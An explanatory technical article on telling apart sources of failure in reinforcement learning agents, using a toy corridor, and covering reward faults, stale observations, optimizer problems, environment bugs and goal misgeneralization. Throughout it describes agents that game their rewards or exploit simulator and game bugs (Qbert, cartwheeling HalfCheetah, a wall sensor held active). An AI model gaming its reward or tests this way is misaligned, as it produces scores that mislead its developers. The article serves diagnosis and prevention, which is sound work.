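# Sources of failure in reinforcement learning agents, and how to tell them apart

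## Parts of a reinforcement learning system and the five sources of failure

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot or a coding task, and receives a number, called the reward, after each action. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train game players, robot controllers and, more recently, large language models.

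Reinforcement learning agents fail often, and it is hard to tell from where a failure appears where it began. A low score can come from a badly chosen reward, a sensor that delivers old readings, a bug in the simulator or a wrong setting in the learning algorithm. An agent with a high score may also have failed, by collecting its reward in a way nobody wanted. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, warns that deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, often fails silently: the training curve may rise while performance on the real task gets worse. A silent fault is one that raises no error during training. A symptom is what an observer sees of a failure, such as a flat curve or odd behaviour. The source is the part of the training system where the fault began.

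### The training loop

A corridor of nine cells, numbered 0 to 8, can illustrate the parts of a reinforcement learning system. The agent starts in cell 4. For each attempt, the environment randomly picks one end of the corridor for a coin, and a flag shows which end it picked. The attempt finishes when the agent reaches either end, or after 50 steps. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the coin and no other reward.

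The state is the complete description of the environment: the agent's position, the coin's side, and the number of steps so far. The observation is the information about the state that the agent receives, here its position and the flag. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of a widely used introduction, makes the same distinction and notes that an observation may be partial. An action is a move left or right. An episode is one attempt from start to finish. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. The corridor agent's policy is deterministic and has no memory or clock, so the same position and flag always produce the same move.

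The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode:

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

where T is the last step. Many algorithms shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ a little below 1, which gives r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, use no discounting in their environments and describe the discount inside their agents as an optimization trick. The corridor follows that practice: returns are plain sums unless a γ appears. A healthy agent reads the flag, walks four steps and takes the coin, for a return of 1.0 and a success rate of 100%. The learning curve plots the average return against training time.

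Most algorithms also keep a value estimate V(s), a running guess at the return still to come from state s. After each step the trainer (the program that runs the learning algorithm) moves the guess towards a target,

r + γ(1 − d)V(s′)

where s′ is the next state and d is 1 if the episode has just ended and 0 otherwise. The end signal d matters more than its size suggests. Suppose it goes missing, and the trainer takes the next episode's start for the state that follows the coin. With γ = 0.99 the estimate for cell 4 then climbs towards 24.6, although the true discounted return of a healthy agent from there is 0.97. Nothing in the corridor is wrong in that case, and neither is the reward.

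### The reward and the intended objective

Designers start with an intended objective, which is what they want from the agent, and then try to express it as a reward. Leike and colleagues made the difference between the two measurable by giving each of their test environments two functions. The agent learns from the reward function R, while a second function R*, hidden from the agent, scores how well it does what the designers want. Leike and colleagues call a failure a robustness problem if R and R* agree, and a specification problem if they differ. Much of the difficulty outside a test suite is that nobody has R* written down.

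Let J(π) be the average return of a policy π under R, and J*(π) its average score under R*. The difference between R and R* matters when it changes how policies rank. If a policy π beats another policy π′ on J but loses to it on J*, an algorithm that maximises J perfectly can still produce the worse behaviour. A reward that gives 10 for the coin instead of 1 differs greatly from R* in value but leaves the ranking unchanged.

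*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three objectives: the ideal objective that the designers have in mind, the design objective that they used to build the system, and the revealed objective that best describes the agent's behaviour. A bad reward makes the design objective differ from the ideal one. The agent's behaviour can also depart from the design objective, even when that objective has no flaw.

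### The same loop for language models

When the agent is a language model, the environment presents a prompt, such as a mathematics problem, and the model writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A program called the verifier, such as a set of unit tests or an exact-match check, then scores the answer, and this score is the reward. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book organised around failed training runs, distinguishes this method from supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model the form of good answers, and from preference tuning, in which a learned judge supplies the score.

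| Part | Corridor | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | position, coin's side, step count | the task, the text so far, any files or tools in use |
| Observation | position and flag | the formatted prompt and the text so far |
| Action | left or right | the next token |
| Episode | up to 50 steps | one sampled answer, sometimes with tool calls |
| Reward | 1 for the coin | the verifier's score |

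The last step is to update the model. A common algorithm called GRPO samples several answers to one prompt and compares each score with the group's average. It then makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. If all the answers in a group score 0, every difference from the average is also 0, so the model learns nothing from that prompt.

One symptom covered in Verma's book is a reward stuck at zero, for which it recommends first checking the spread of scores within a group, the program that extracts the final answer from the model's text, and the reward for correct format. This symptom can have several sources. If the extractor rejects "1/2" when the answer key has 0.5, the fault is in the reward. If a template cuts off the end of each question, the fault is in what the model observes. The problems may also be too hard for the model, in which case no part is broken.

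### The five sources

A *reward fault* is present when the reward, as computed at its origin, ranks some unwanted behaviour above wanted behaviour, or gives no usable signal. Case (a) in the corridor is an example of the first kind. Someone adds a marker at cell 5 that gives a reward of 0.1 for each entry. An agent that steps back and forth between cells 4 and 5 never reaches the coin, but it enters the marker on steps 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 49, for a return of 2.5 from 25 entries. Walking to the coin returns 1.1 if it lies on the right and 1.0 if it lies on the left. An agent with a clock could loop first and fetch the coin at the end, but this one has no clock, so it must do one or the other.

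*SOLE-R1* (2026) distinguishes the two halves of that definition in robot training where the only reward comes from a model that watches video. It compares the success that the reward model perceives with true success. When perceived success is high but true success is low, the failure is reward hacking, because the robot has found behaviour that inflates the score. When both are low, the paper calls the failure signal-limited, meaning that the reward is too flat or too noisy to learn from. When general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini supplied the reward, the failures were mainly reward hacking, while failures with the paper's own reward model were more often signal-limited.

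An *observation fault* means that the agent or the trainer receives missing, stale or altered data although the environment behaves correctly. In case (b) the flag comes from the previous episode. Since the environment picks the coin's side afresh each episode, the old flag carries no information, and every policy that walks to an end finds the coin half the time, for a return of 0.5. Observation faults also include rewards and end signals that are changed or lost on their way to the trainer, such as the missing end signal above. For language models, prompt formatting is a likely source of these faults. Verma records a fingerprint of the formatted prompt template with every saved model, because scores are misleading when the format differs between training and evaluation.

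An *optimizer pathology* is a failure of the learning algorithm, its implementation or its settings to find a good policy even though the reward, observations and environment are sound. In case (c), the learner stops exploring too early. It has found the right-hand coin a few times. When the flag points left, it has tried going right and earned nothing, but it has never gone far enough left to earn anything either. Both moves therefore have an estimated value of zero, and the learner breaks the tie by going right. From then on it always goes right, and its return is 0.5.

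An *environment bug* means that the simulator, game or task code does not behave as its designers intended. In case (d), the designers wanted the coin on a random side, but a bug in the reset, the routine that sets up each new episode, always puts it on the right. The flag reports this correctly. The agent sees coins only on the right, so it learns to go right and earns 1.0.

In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent trained with correct rewards learns a goal that fits the training situations, then competently pursues it in situations where it is wrong. Unlike the other four sources of failure, this can occur even when every component works as its designers meant. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced the idea with an agent that learned to fetch a coin from a fixed place and kept walking there after the coin was moved. In case (e), the designers trained the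 agent only on levels where the coin was on the right. "Go right" and "go where the flag points" earn the same reward on those levels, and the agent happened to learn "go right".

*Capability misgeneralization*, usually contrasted with goal misgeneralization, means that the agent does not competently pursue any goal in new situations. The term describes an outcome and does not specify its source. Shah and colleagues show both outcomes in a single agent, trained to visit coloured spheres in the right order alongside a bot that knows the order. When they replaced the bot with one that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully while its reward kept falling. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map.

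| Case | Fault | Return in training | Success in training | Success on mixed levels | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | none | 1.0 | 100% | 100% | none |
| (a) | marker pays 0.1 per entry | 2.5 | 0% | 0% | reward fault |
| (b) | flag from the previous episode | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | observation fault |
| (c) | exploration stops early | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | optimizer pathology |
| (d) | reset bug, coin always right | 1.0 | 100% | 50% | environment bug |
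| (e) | designers chose right-hand coins only | 1.0 | 100% | 50% | goal misgeneralization |

Fault injection means planting a known fault in a working system to see whether a check detects it. The corridor is a very small example. The table is useful for its repeated rows. Cases (b) and (c) have the same numbers throughout, and so do (d) and (e).

### The repair test and its weak points

The table's last column follows the repair test, which assigns a failure to the part whose correction alone would have prevented it. Correcting only the flag in (b) and training again gives a return of 1.0, so the source of that failure is the observation.

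This is a working rule, chosen because an engineer can act on the result. Published schemes classify failures differently. *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026) sorts failures of language-model training into 16 types and five families, and it puts corrupted observations and wrong end signals under tool and environment faults. The repair test separates them from environment bugs because they are corrected in different code. Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, use only two categories. They give the same task to the agent and to an independent planner that searches for a solution. If the planner succeeds where the agent fails, they classify the failure as an agent error, which includes incomplete observations and wrong rewards as well as training flaws. If no safe plan exists, they classify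 it as an environment error. A planner can reach the coin in all five corridor cases, so all five would be agent errors. By design, the method does not locate the faulty training step. Because the schemes use different categories, a reader has to translate between them before comparing diagnoses.

The rule has two weak points. The first is that several repairs may each be enough. In case (a), removing the marker's reward ends the looping. So does cutting the step limit from 50 to 18, because nine entries earn 0.9 and the coin earns at least 1.0. A discount factor of 0.9 also works, because the loop is then worth 0.52 from the start and the coin at least 0.73. Read literally, the rule then allows the source to be the reward, the environment or the algorithm. The word "correction" helps narrow this down. The designers intended the step limit and the discount factor to have the values they had,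 so changing either is a workaround, while the marker's reward conflicts with the intended objective.

That reading does not work for every case. In (e), the obvious repair is to add levels with the coin on the left, but the designers chose the levels themselves, and every component works as designed. Because no part is broken, the failure is classified under the learned goal, though it is still disputed whether goal misgeneralization is fundamentally a fault in the training data.

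The other weak point is that one fault may hide another. Suppose the corridor has both (b) and (c). If only the flag is repaired, the learner still always goes right and earns 0.5. If only the exploration is repaired, the flag is still stale and the return is again 0.5. Neither repair helps alone, so the test doesn't identify a source, and an engineer who tries one repair at a time may wrongly conclude that neither part is at fault. Combining (a) and (c) is worse, because a correct repair can make the agent less successful. With both faults, the agent always goes right, crosses the marker once on the way and finds the coin half the time, for an average return of 0.6 and 50% success. After the exploration is repaired, the agent discovers the loop, and its return rises to 2.5 while success, the measure that matters, drops to zero.

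Combinations like this can also occur outside toy corridors. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that designers can specify a goal imperfectly and the agent can then also generalize badly. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains how repairing one fault can make behaviour worse. If an agent plans with learned models of reward and of how the world responds, improving the world model should reduce incompetent behaviour in new situations. But if the reward model is biased, the same improvement lets the agent plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

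### Two questions from Google DeepMind's course

Google DeepMind's *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM Alignment team* offers a quicker way to sort failures. In *AGI safety course workbook*, Shah and Krakovna ask whether the training data was incorrect and whether the failed system is acting competently towards a goal. For a reinforcement learning agent, the training data here is the reward it received.

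| Was the reward wrong? | Does the agent pursue some goal competently? | Name of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | specification gaming |
| no | yes | goal misgeneralization |
| no | no | capability misgeneralization |

Specification gaming is the behaviour that results from a ranking fault in the reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a related term, goal misspecification, for a goal that is an imperfect proxy for the intended one. The table has no row for an incorrect reward combined with an incompetent agent, but this combination does occur in the signal-limited failure from the robot experiments, where the reward is too weak for the agent to learn anything from.

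The workbook adds a quiz whose fourth permitted answer is "It depends", for cases with too little information. One case is InstructGPT, a language model that its developers trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, but that still explains how to break into a neighbour's house. If the human raters never rewarded such answers, this could be goal misgeneralization. But the raters were told to put helpfulness first during training, so they may well have rewarded harmful answers, in which case the fault was in the reward. Shah and colleagues had discussed a similar answer from the same model, about stealing from a shop, and left the case open. One of the model's developers guessed that the ratings on such questions were noisy. Settling the question would require evidence from the rating records, because the model's answers alone are not enough.

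Another quiz case is an agent that plays the video game Qbert. It baits an enemy into following it off a cliff, earns enough points for an extra life, and repeats this endlessly. This is the same kind of failure as case (a). Changing the score would have stopped it, and so would changing the game's rule for extra lives. The two questions do not cover which of these to change.

The table classifies case (a) of the corridor correctly. In (b), (c), (d) and (e), the reward is correct and the agent walks straight to an end of the corridor, so the answers are no and yes, and the table classifies all four as goal misgeneralization. The fuller definition that Shah and colleagues use excludes (b) and (c), because it requires good behaviour in training and these agents never behaved well, but it still groups (d) with (e). The third row also mixes kinds of fault, since the upside-down view belongs there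 by its outcome but the repair test would classify it as an observation fault. The questions work well for their intended purpose of telling a bad reward from a badly learned goal once the rest of the system is known to work, but they do not separate environment, observation and optimizer faults.

### Telling apart failures with equal curves

In (b) and (c) the return settles at 0.5, and watching the agent may not tell them apart, since an agent with a useless flag can settle on "always go right" as easily as on anything else. Comparing the flag with the coin's true side in each episode does tell them apart. The flag always matches the coin in (c), while in (b) it matches about half the time and always matches the *previous* episode's coin. Ten episodes are enough to be nearly certain, since a stale flag has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the coin in all ten.

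If the logs lack the coin's position, splitting the returns by flag direction can still distinguish (b) from (c) for an agent that always goes right. In (c), the agent earns 1.0 when the flag points right and 0 when it points left. In (b), it averages 0.5 in both cases. A third option is to run a scripted policy, a few lines of code that walk wherever the flag points. This policy earns about 0.5 in (b) and 1.0 in (c), where its score proves that the observations suffice and that the failure is in the learner.

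Cases (d) and (e) need a different approach, because both agents look perfect in training and the first task is to detect that anything is wrong. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) reports the closest real experiment. Its maze has two arms, with a reward pill at the end of one, and a floor of grass or sand. Agent A trained only on mazes where the floor type matched the pill's side, while agent B trained on all four combinations of floor and pill position. In mazes of the kind A had trained on, the two were indistinguishable, and each chose the left arm with probability 0.996 when the pill was there. The researchers could tell them apart only by intervening, which they did by placing the pill independently of the floor. B still went left for a left-hand pill with probability 0.996, but A did so with probability 0.536, close to chance,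 because it had learned to follow the floor.

In the corridor, mixed levels also show what the agent learned, and success falls to 50% in both (d) and (e). The mixed levels must not come from the faulty reset, or the test in (d) will show 100% as well. This test can't show why the agent learned what it did, because both training logs contain only right-hand coins. Requesting a level with a left-hand coin separates the two cases without involving an agent. The coin appears on the right in (d) and on the left in (e), where the code could place it there but nobody had requested it.

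A 50% success rate could also have another cause. Neither agent saw a left-pointing flag in training, and an agent might respond to one by dithering in the middle until time runs out. This agent would also succeed on exactly half the mixed levels, but its failure would be capability misgeneralization. Episode length distinguishes it from an agent that has learned "go right", which finishes every episode in 4 steps. The dithering agent takes 4 steps on right-hand levels and 50 on left-hand ones, an average of 27.

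### The order of checks

These measurements are easy to make in a corridor but much harder in a large system, so it matters where to begin. The working order is environment, observations, learning algorithm, reward, and then learned goal. Each check assumes that the earlier ones passed.

The environment comes first because scripts can test it without a trained agent, and because the next check compares the agent's observations with the environment's true state. In (d) the flag and the coin agree every time, so the observations correctly pass, but an engineer who started with the observations would learn nothing about the reset.

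Testing the learning algorithm requires a task whose best possible return is known. PyTorch's *Debugging RL* recommends small problems of this kind as a first check on an implementation. The corridor's best return is 1.0 if the flag is right but 0.5 if it is stale, so a stale flag would make a flawless learner look broken. *Debugging RL* also recommends watching the agent, which can reveal an exploit or a bug that learning curves don't show.

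The reward check comes after the learner check because it compares return with real success in trained agents, and a weak learner may never find the behaviour that the reward wrongly favours, as when (c) hid the loop in (a). Bista instead checks that the reward agrees with task metrics before checking the implementation, and tunes the algorithm last. That order makes sense when someone already suspects a loophole, because a scripted test takes only a minute and involves no learning. Here, a script that loops at the marker scores 2.5, against roughly 1 for a script that fetches the coin. But scripts only cover exploits that somebody has thought of, and finding the others requires a good enough learner.

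The learned goal comes last because its definition assumes that the rewards are correct and that the agent is competent enough to pursue something. Shah and colleagues likewise advise making sure the scoring function is correct before trying to prevent goal misgeneralization. After any repair, the later checks have to be repeated on a newly trained agent. For example, in the corridor with both (a) and (c), the return is 0.6 until someone repairs the exploration, and the problem with the marker shows up only in the agent trained after that repair.

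## Checking the environment for bugs

An environment bug can lower the return or raise it. A door that never opens lowers it, and the resulting flat learning curve looks just like that of a weak learner. A bug that raises the return produces a curve that looks like success. The learning algorithm tends to find such bugs because it makes whatever preceded a high return more likely, and the reward doesn't distinguish what the designers intended from what they didn't. Suppose a glitch occurs in one random episode out of 10,000. Someone who tests the environment by playing 100 episodes has about a 1% chance of seeing it. A training run of ten million episodes would encounter it about 1,000 times by chance alone, and each time it raises the return, the agent becomes more likely to repeat it.

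Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour in *AI Finds A Way*. They distinguish agents that game a training signal from agents that break the intended constraints of their environment, which lets them do things their developers thought impossible.

### Physics, game and reset bugs

Physics simulators advance in small time steps and store numbers with limited precision, and agents have exploited both. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such cases, includes simulated creatures that sank into the floor between time steps and gained free energy when the simulator pushed them back out. Other creatures reached unrealistic speeds by twitching, which accumulated small simulator errors. An evolved program for landing aircraft produced forces too large for the computer to store. These values overflowed to zero, so the simulator gave the landing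 a perfect score.

Games also have bugs. One program on the list, about to lose at ice hockey, made an opposing player vanish and forced a draw. But it isn't always clear whether a trick exploits a bug. An agent playing *Montezuma's Revenge* made a key reappear, which the game's designers may have intended, according to the list.

A reset that always returns the same starting state keeps the agent from exploring other states and leads it to overfit. *μPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024), which classifies real faults drawn from 2,787 developer posts, lists this one under the training process. Under the repair test, it is an environment bug only if the designers meant the start to vary, as they did in case (d) of the corridor.

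### Three exploits in detail

*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) describes an agent trained to play the Atari game Qbert, in which the player hops between platforms. The training method was an evolution strategy, which tests randomly altered copies of a neural network and moves the network towards the copies that score best. After completing the first level, the agent jumped between platforms, seemingly at random. The second level did not start. Instead, the platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million within the episode's limit of 25,000 steps. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain why the game behaved this way.

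The bug became apparent only after longer training. After the shorter of two training budgets, none of the three Qbert runs averaged more than 8,000 points. After the longer one, the best run averaged 263,242 over 30 test episodes, with a standard deviation of 433,050, while the other two averaged about 16,700 and 5,100. Even the best agent could not trigger the bug reliably. It scored low in 22 of its 30 episodes, so the other eight accounted for nearly all of its average. A standard deviation larger than the mean is a reason to look at individual episodes.

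The second case comes from HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner in the physics simulator MuJoCo that earns reward for forward speed. In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) used a program to tune the settings of an algorithm that learns a model of the simulator and plans with it. Some of the tuned agents cartwheeled instead of running. Describing the same work in *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain that an agent can turn a stumble into a cartwheel and chain cartwheels to build up speed. Eventually the numbers overflowed, and MuJoCo logged a warning that the simulation was unstable.

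The five best agents reached returns of around 50,000, and tuning improved returns about tenfold over the settings chosen by human experts. Zhang and colleagues stopped plotting each curve once a third of the agents in that search had crashed the simulator. One variant of their search returned agents to an earlier checkpoint whenever performance dropped sharply. When this variant tuned the planner's settings, most agents finished at around 10,000 and none learned to cartwheel, because the search replaced stumbling agents before they could turn a fall into a cartwheel. The same environment can therefore look sound or broken depending on how the search treats temporary failures.

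The third exploit is harder to notice. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2019) built eight tasks in a simulated 3D world for *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems*. In one, a door stays open only while an object touches a sensor on the wall. The agent has to stack two blocks so that one rests against the sensor, then walk through the door to a large apple, which supplies the reward. Three people recorded 100 demonstrations, stacking the blocks as intended. The agent trained on a mixture of those demonstrations and its own experience. It instead found that if it pressed a block against the sensor in a precise way, the sensor stayed active after the contact ended.

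In Qbert and HalfCheetah, the scores alone would make an engineer suspicious. In the block-stacking task, the agent collected the apple as intended and did not outscore the average human demonstrator, so its score would not have exposed the bug. The demonstrations would not have exposed it either, because stacking the blocks never triggers it.

### Time limits treated as endings

Wrong episode ends do their damage through the value estimate. Take a robot that earns 1 for every step it stays upright and could stay upright forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, its true value is

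1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

When a robot's task has no natural end, engineers usually stop each episode after T steps so that the robot can practise from fresh starting positions. The trainer's target for each step is r + γ(1 − d)V(s′), where V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state and d is 1 if the task has ended and 0 otherwise. Suppose r = 1, γ = 0.99 and V(s′) = 100. If the environment reports the time limit as a real ending, then d = 1 and the last step's target is 1. The correct target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, because the task could have continued.

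The error spreads to the other steps. If the robot cannot see a clock and all its upright states look alike, one update in T has the target 1 and the rest have 1 + 0.99V. The estimate then settles where

V = 1 + 0.99(1 − 1/T)V

which gives 91.0 for T = 1,000, 75.2 for T = 300 and only 33.6 for T = 50. This can change behaviour. If a switch ends the episode for a single payment of 80, a robot with the correct estimate ignores it, but one trained on 300-step episodes presses it. No error message appears at any point.

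*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli et al., 2017) shows that the right fix depends on the intended objective. If the task itself ends at the time limit, the target of 1 is correct, but the agent needs to observe how much time remains. If the limit exists only for training, the target should still include the estimated future value at a timeout, which the paper calls partial-episode bootstrapping.

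The smallest experiment in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* uses a grid with two goals, which give rewards of 50 and 20. Each move carries a penalty of 1, and episodes end after three steps. The standard agent always walked towards the nearest goal, even when it had too little time to reach it. An agent that observed the remaining time stayed still when it was too late to reach a goal. An agent trained with partial-episode bootstrapping learned to head for the goal with the reward of 50, which is the best policy when there is no time limit.

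Pardo and colleagues also found the effect in physics simulations. They trained two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Walker, on 300-step episodes and tested them for up to a million steps. Partial-episode bootstrapping clearly beat the standard version of the same algorithm, and a Hopper trained on only 200-step episodes learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps. The gap was larger in a cube-pushing task with 50-step training episodes and 1,000-step tests. For tasks that do end at the time limit, they added the remaining time to the agent's observations, which improved performance and stability on 19 standard control tasks. With this information, Hopper learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out.

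Pardo and colleagues also re-examined an earlier finding that a large replay buffer, the store of past experience from which many algorithms learn, could badly slow learning in a grid task. They reproduced the result, then changed only the treatment of timeouts. Learning became much faster, and the buffer's size made almost no difference. The slowdown had come mostly from the way timeouts were treated, although it had looked like a weakness of the learning algorithm.

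At the time, Gym was the most widely used interface for environments, and by default it wrapped its tasks in code that reported a timeout as a termination. Its successor, Gymnasium, returns two flags after each step, *terminated* for a real ending and *truncated* for a cut-off such as a time limit. Either flag should start a new episode, but only *terminated* should set d to 1. Code that merges the two flags before they reach the trainer reintroduces the error as an observation fault.

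The length of the time limit matters even when the environment flags timeouts correctly. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the time limit changed how often an untrained policy reached the goal within 20,000 steps, and final performance rose with the number of these early successes. A badly chosen limit can therefore look like an exploration failure.

### Broken tasks for language models

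For a language model, the environment of a coding or research task usually consists of a written instruction, a container (an isolated computer system with its own files and tools) and tests. These parts can contradict each other. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that instructs the agent to inspect a project's history with the program git, in a container where git is not installed. An impossible task provides no training signal under GRPO. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, the success rate levels off at 85% at best, and an engineer may spend days tuning the learning algorithm when the agent already solves every solvable task.

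Most published bug counts come from benchmarks, which have the same structure as training environments. Wang and colleagues had the language model Claude Opus 4.7 read the definitions of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, without running the tasks. It found major issues, which the audit defined as making a task unsolvable, in 25.7% of them. The share was 14.1% in coding, 20.6% in agentic and tool-use tasks, and 42.2% in safety benchmarks. These figures include unclear instructions and faulty tests as well as environment problems. Environment problems were near zero in plain question answering and more common in tasks that needed complex software to run.

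The reliability of the 25.7% figure depends on the auditor's accuracy. In one comparison, an audit that used an earlier model and also read records of agents' attempts found 14 of 21 issues that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had fixed independently. On seven tasks outside that list, a manual review fully confirmed about 73% of the audit's findings. The audit missed some real defects and reported some false ones, so the true share of defective tasks could be higher or lower than 25.7%. Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores on two benchmarks by nearly 10%, which would happen if the tasks were broken, but also if the auditor had wrongly flagged hard tasks.

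Smaller audits have firmer evidence for each defect. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to compare each task's instruction, reference solution, tests and environment. They found 12 defects in the 102 tasks of ScienceAgentBench, and its creators confirmed all 12. Experts had already reviewed the tasks in several rounds. In one defective task, the instruction named a different data file from the one the reference solution read. In a second benchmark, BIXBench, human experts had separately revised 17 of 50 tasks. Auditing those 50 tasks with five models cost less than $15. The procedure also includes a check similar to the repair test, in which the auditor reports several findings as a single defect if one fix would resolve them.

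*ProbeAgent* (2026) reports a manual check of 20 environments, which found a wrong expected answer in one and either a wrong answer or an ambiguous output format in six. With only 20 environments checked, the true rate of wrong expected answers could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. The paper also reports that 3.1% of 940 agent failures were artifacts of the harness, the program that runs the agent and its tests. This share can be small even when many tasks are flawed, because an agent can solve an ambiguous task or fail it for a reason unrelated to the ambiguity.

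A task that no agent has solved may still be solvable. *SEATauBench* (2026), which translates customer-service tasks into Southeast Asian languages, counts a task as solvable if at least one of nine runs succeeds. All 114 English telecom tasks met this criterion, as did 94.7% to 99.1% of the tasks in each translated version. Translation can break a task, because changing one identifier may invalidate a tool call. But an agent that solves a task one time in ten still has a 39% chance of failing all nine runs. Running the reference solution is a better test. In *ProbeAgent*, there were nine environments that no agent had solved, and all nine accepted their reference solutions.

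### The checks in order

*Interface checkers* come first because they run in seconds. Gymnasium and Stable-Baselines3, a popular training library, each include one. They confirm that observations have the declared shape, type and range, and that the environment's functions return what the training code requires. Gymnasium's also tests whether the same random seed reproduces the same start. Neither checks whether the environment matches the intended task, so case (d), where the coin always lies on the right, passes, and the faulty wall sensor would too.

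*Scripted and random policies* can test whether the environment implements the intended task, if someone can work out the correct return in advance. In the corridor, a policy that moves left or right at random reaches an end within 50 steps 97.7% of the time and finds the coin half of those times, so its average return is 0.49. The table compares three policies in a healthy corridor, in case (d), and in a corridor where a typo has cut the step limit from 50 to 5.

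| Policy | Healthy | Coin always right | Limit of 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| Follow the flag | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Always go right | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Running the policy that solves the task reveals neither bug. "Always go right" exposes the reset within 20 episodes, since in a working corridor it would collect 20 coins in a row only about once in a million tries. Random moves expose the short limit. It helps to include policies that should do badly. For language models, the reference solution can serve as the scripted policy and an empty answer as a bad one. Scripts still miss bugs that only appear after an unusual sequence of actions, including all three exploits above.

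*Replaying high-scoring episodes* can reveal bugs that the trained agent has learned to exploit. An engineer should save the seed and actions, then watch the best episodes and any that score far above the same policy's usual level. In Qbert, 22 of 30 test episodes did not show the bug, so a randomly chosen one would probably have missed it. If the physics looks suspicious, the engineer can rerun the same policy with a smaller time step, and an exploit that depends on coarse steps should weaken or disappear. Replays miss bugs that lower the return and exploits that no agent has found yet.

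*Range and conservation checks* run inside the environment and stop it when a state breaks a rule. A return of 50,000 over HalfCheetah's 1,000 steps means an average speed of roughly 50 metres per second, while the hand-tuned agents managed about a tenth of that. A limit of 20 metres per second would have raised an alarm long before the overflow. For the wall sensor, one line of code could check that something is touching the sensor whenever it is active. However, someone has to think of each rule, and the checked number may itself be wrong. In the aircraft case, the overflowing force came out as zero, which any range check would accept. A momentum check would have caught the error, because the aircraft stopped even though the computed force was zero.

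*Running a trusted algorithm* on the suspect environment comes last because it requires a full training run. The algorithm should first reproduce a known score on a standard task, using the same version of the simulator that produced that score. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) specifies MuJoCo 1.50.1 for its experiments because the version had made a significant difference in its attempts to replicate published results. If the algorithm then fails on the new environment, a bug there becomes more likely, although the task may be hard or need different settings. A good score doesn't rule out a bug, since any competent learner earns 1.0 in case (d), and a cautious one may never find the cartwheel.

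## Checking what the agent observes

Between the environment and the policy, several pieces of code, often by different authors, rescale, combine and transport each observation. Any of them can cause an observation fault even when the environment works correctly. Most of these faults raise no error, because a wrong observation usually still has the right shape and plausible values.

### The path of one observation

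A wrapper, a layer of code around the environment, usually shrinks Atari's colour images and converts them to greyscale before the agent observes them. OpenAI (2017) found a fault in the greyscale conversion while preparing to release its code for DQN, an algorithm that learns games from screen images. The agent performed poorly in Seaquest, an underwater game. When the developers looked at the converted images, all the fish were missing because the conversion weighted green incorrectly. They corrected the weights and added a function to Gym that lets a person play from the same observations as the agent.

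To check what the agent observes, the engineer needs to inspect the array that enters the neural network, because the image on screen can differ from it. In *Invisible lasers in Space Invaders under frame_skip=4*, a forum thread about an Atari simulator, a user found that enemy lasers vanished from the game window when the simulator skipped frames. The image sent to the agent still contained them. Anyone watching only the window would have wrongly concluded that the agent couldn't see the lasers.

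Neural networks often learn badly when some inputs are far larger than others, so a wrapper subtracts each input's running mean and divides by its running standard deviation. Thomas and colleagues list missing or badly chosen normalisation as a real fault. They cite an earlier study of about 250,000 trained agents, in which normalising observations was critical for high performance in almost every environment.

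A trained policy has to be deployed with the running statistics from its training. Suppose a joint's speed averaged 20 in training, with a standard deviation of 5, so the policy received a speed of 25 as 1. With a fresh normaliser, which starts at mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the policy receives the same speed as 25, far outside the range it trained on. The fault doesn't show in the training curve because it occurs only in deployment, and the robot's clumsy behaviour looks like capability misgeneralization.

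A single frame shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving, so another wrapper stacks the last few frames, usually four. If the wrapper doesn't clear the old frames at a reset, each new episode starts with frames from the previous one. A simulated robot's observations also lack information about motion if they contain joint positions but no velocities.

The last thing to check is how observations get from the environment to the trainer. Training usually runs many copies of an environment at once, and a copy that finishes its episode restarts without waiting for the others. *The Value of Autoresetting* explains two conventions for this in Gymnasium. Suppose time runs out with the corridor agent in cell 6, and the next episode starts in cell 4. Under the next-step convention, the environment returns cell 6, then restarts on the following call and returns cell 4. The trainer has to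 discard that extra step, or it will learn from a jump between cells that no action caused. Under the same-step convention, the environment returns cell 4 immediately and puts cell 6 in a separate field. The trainer needs the value of cell 6, but it will use cell 4's value if it reads the usual field.

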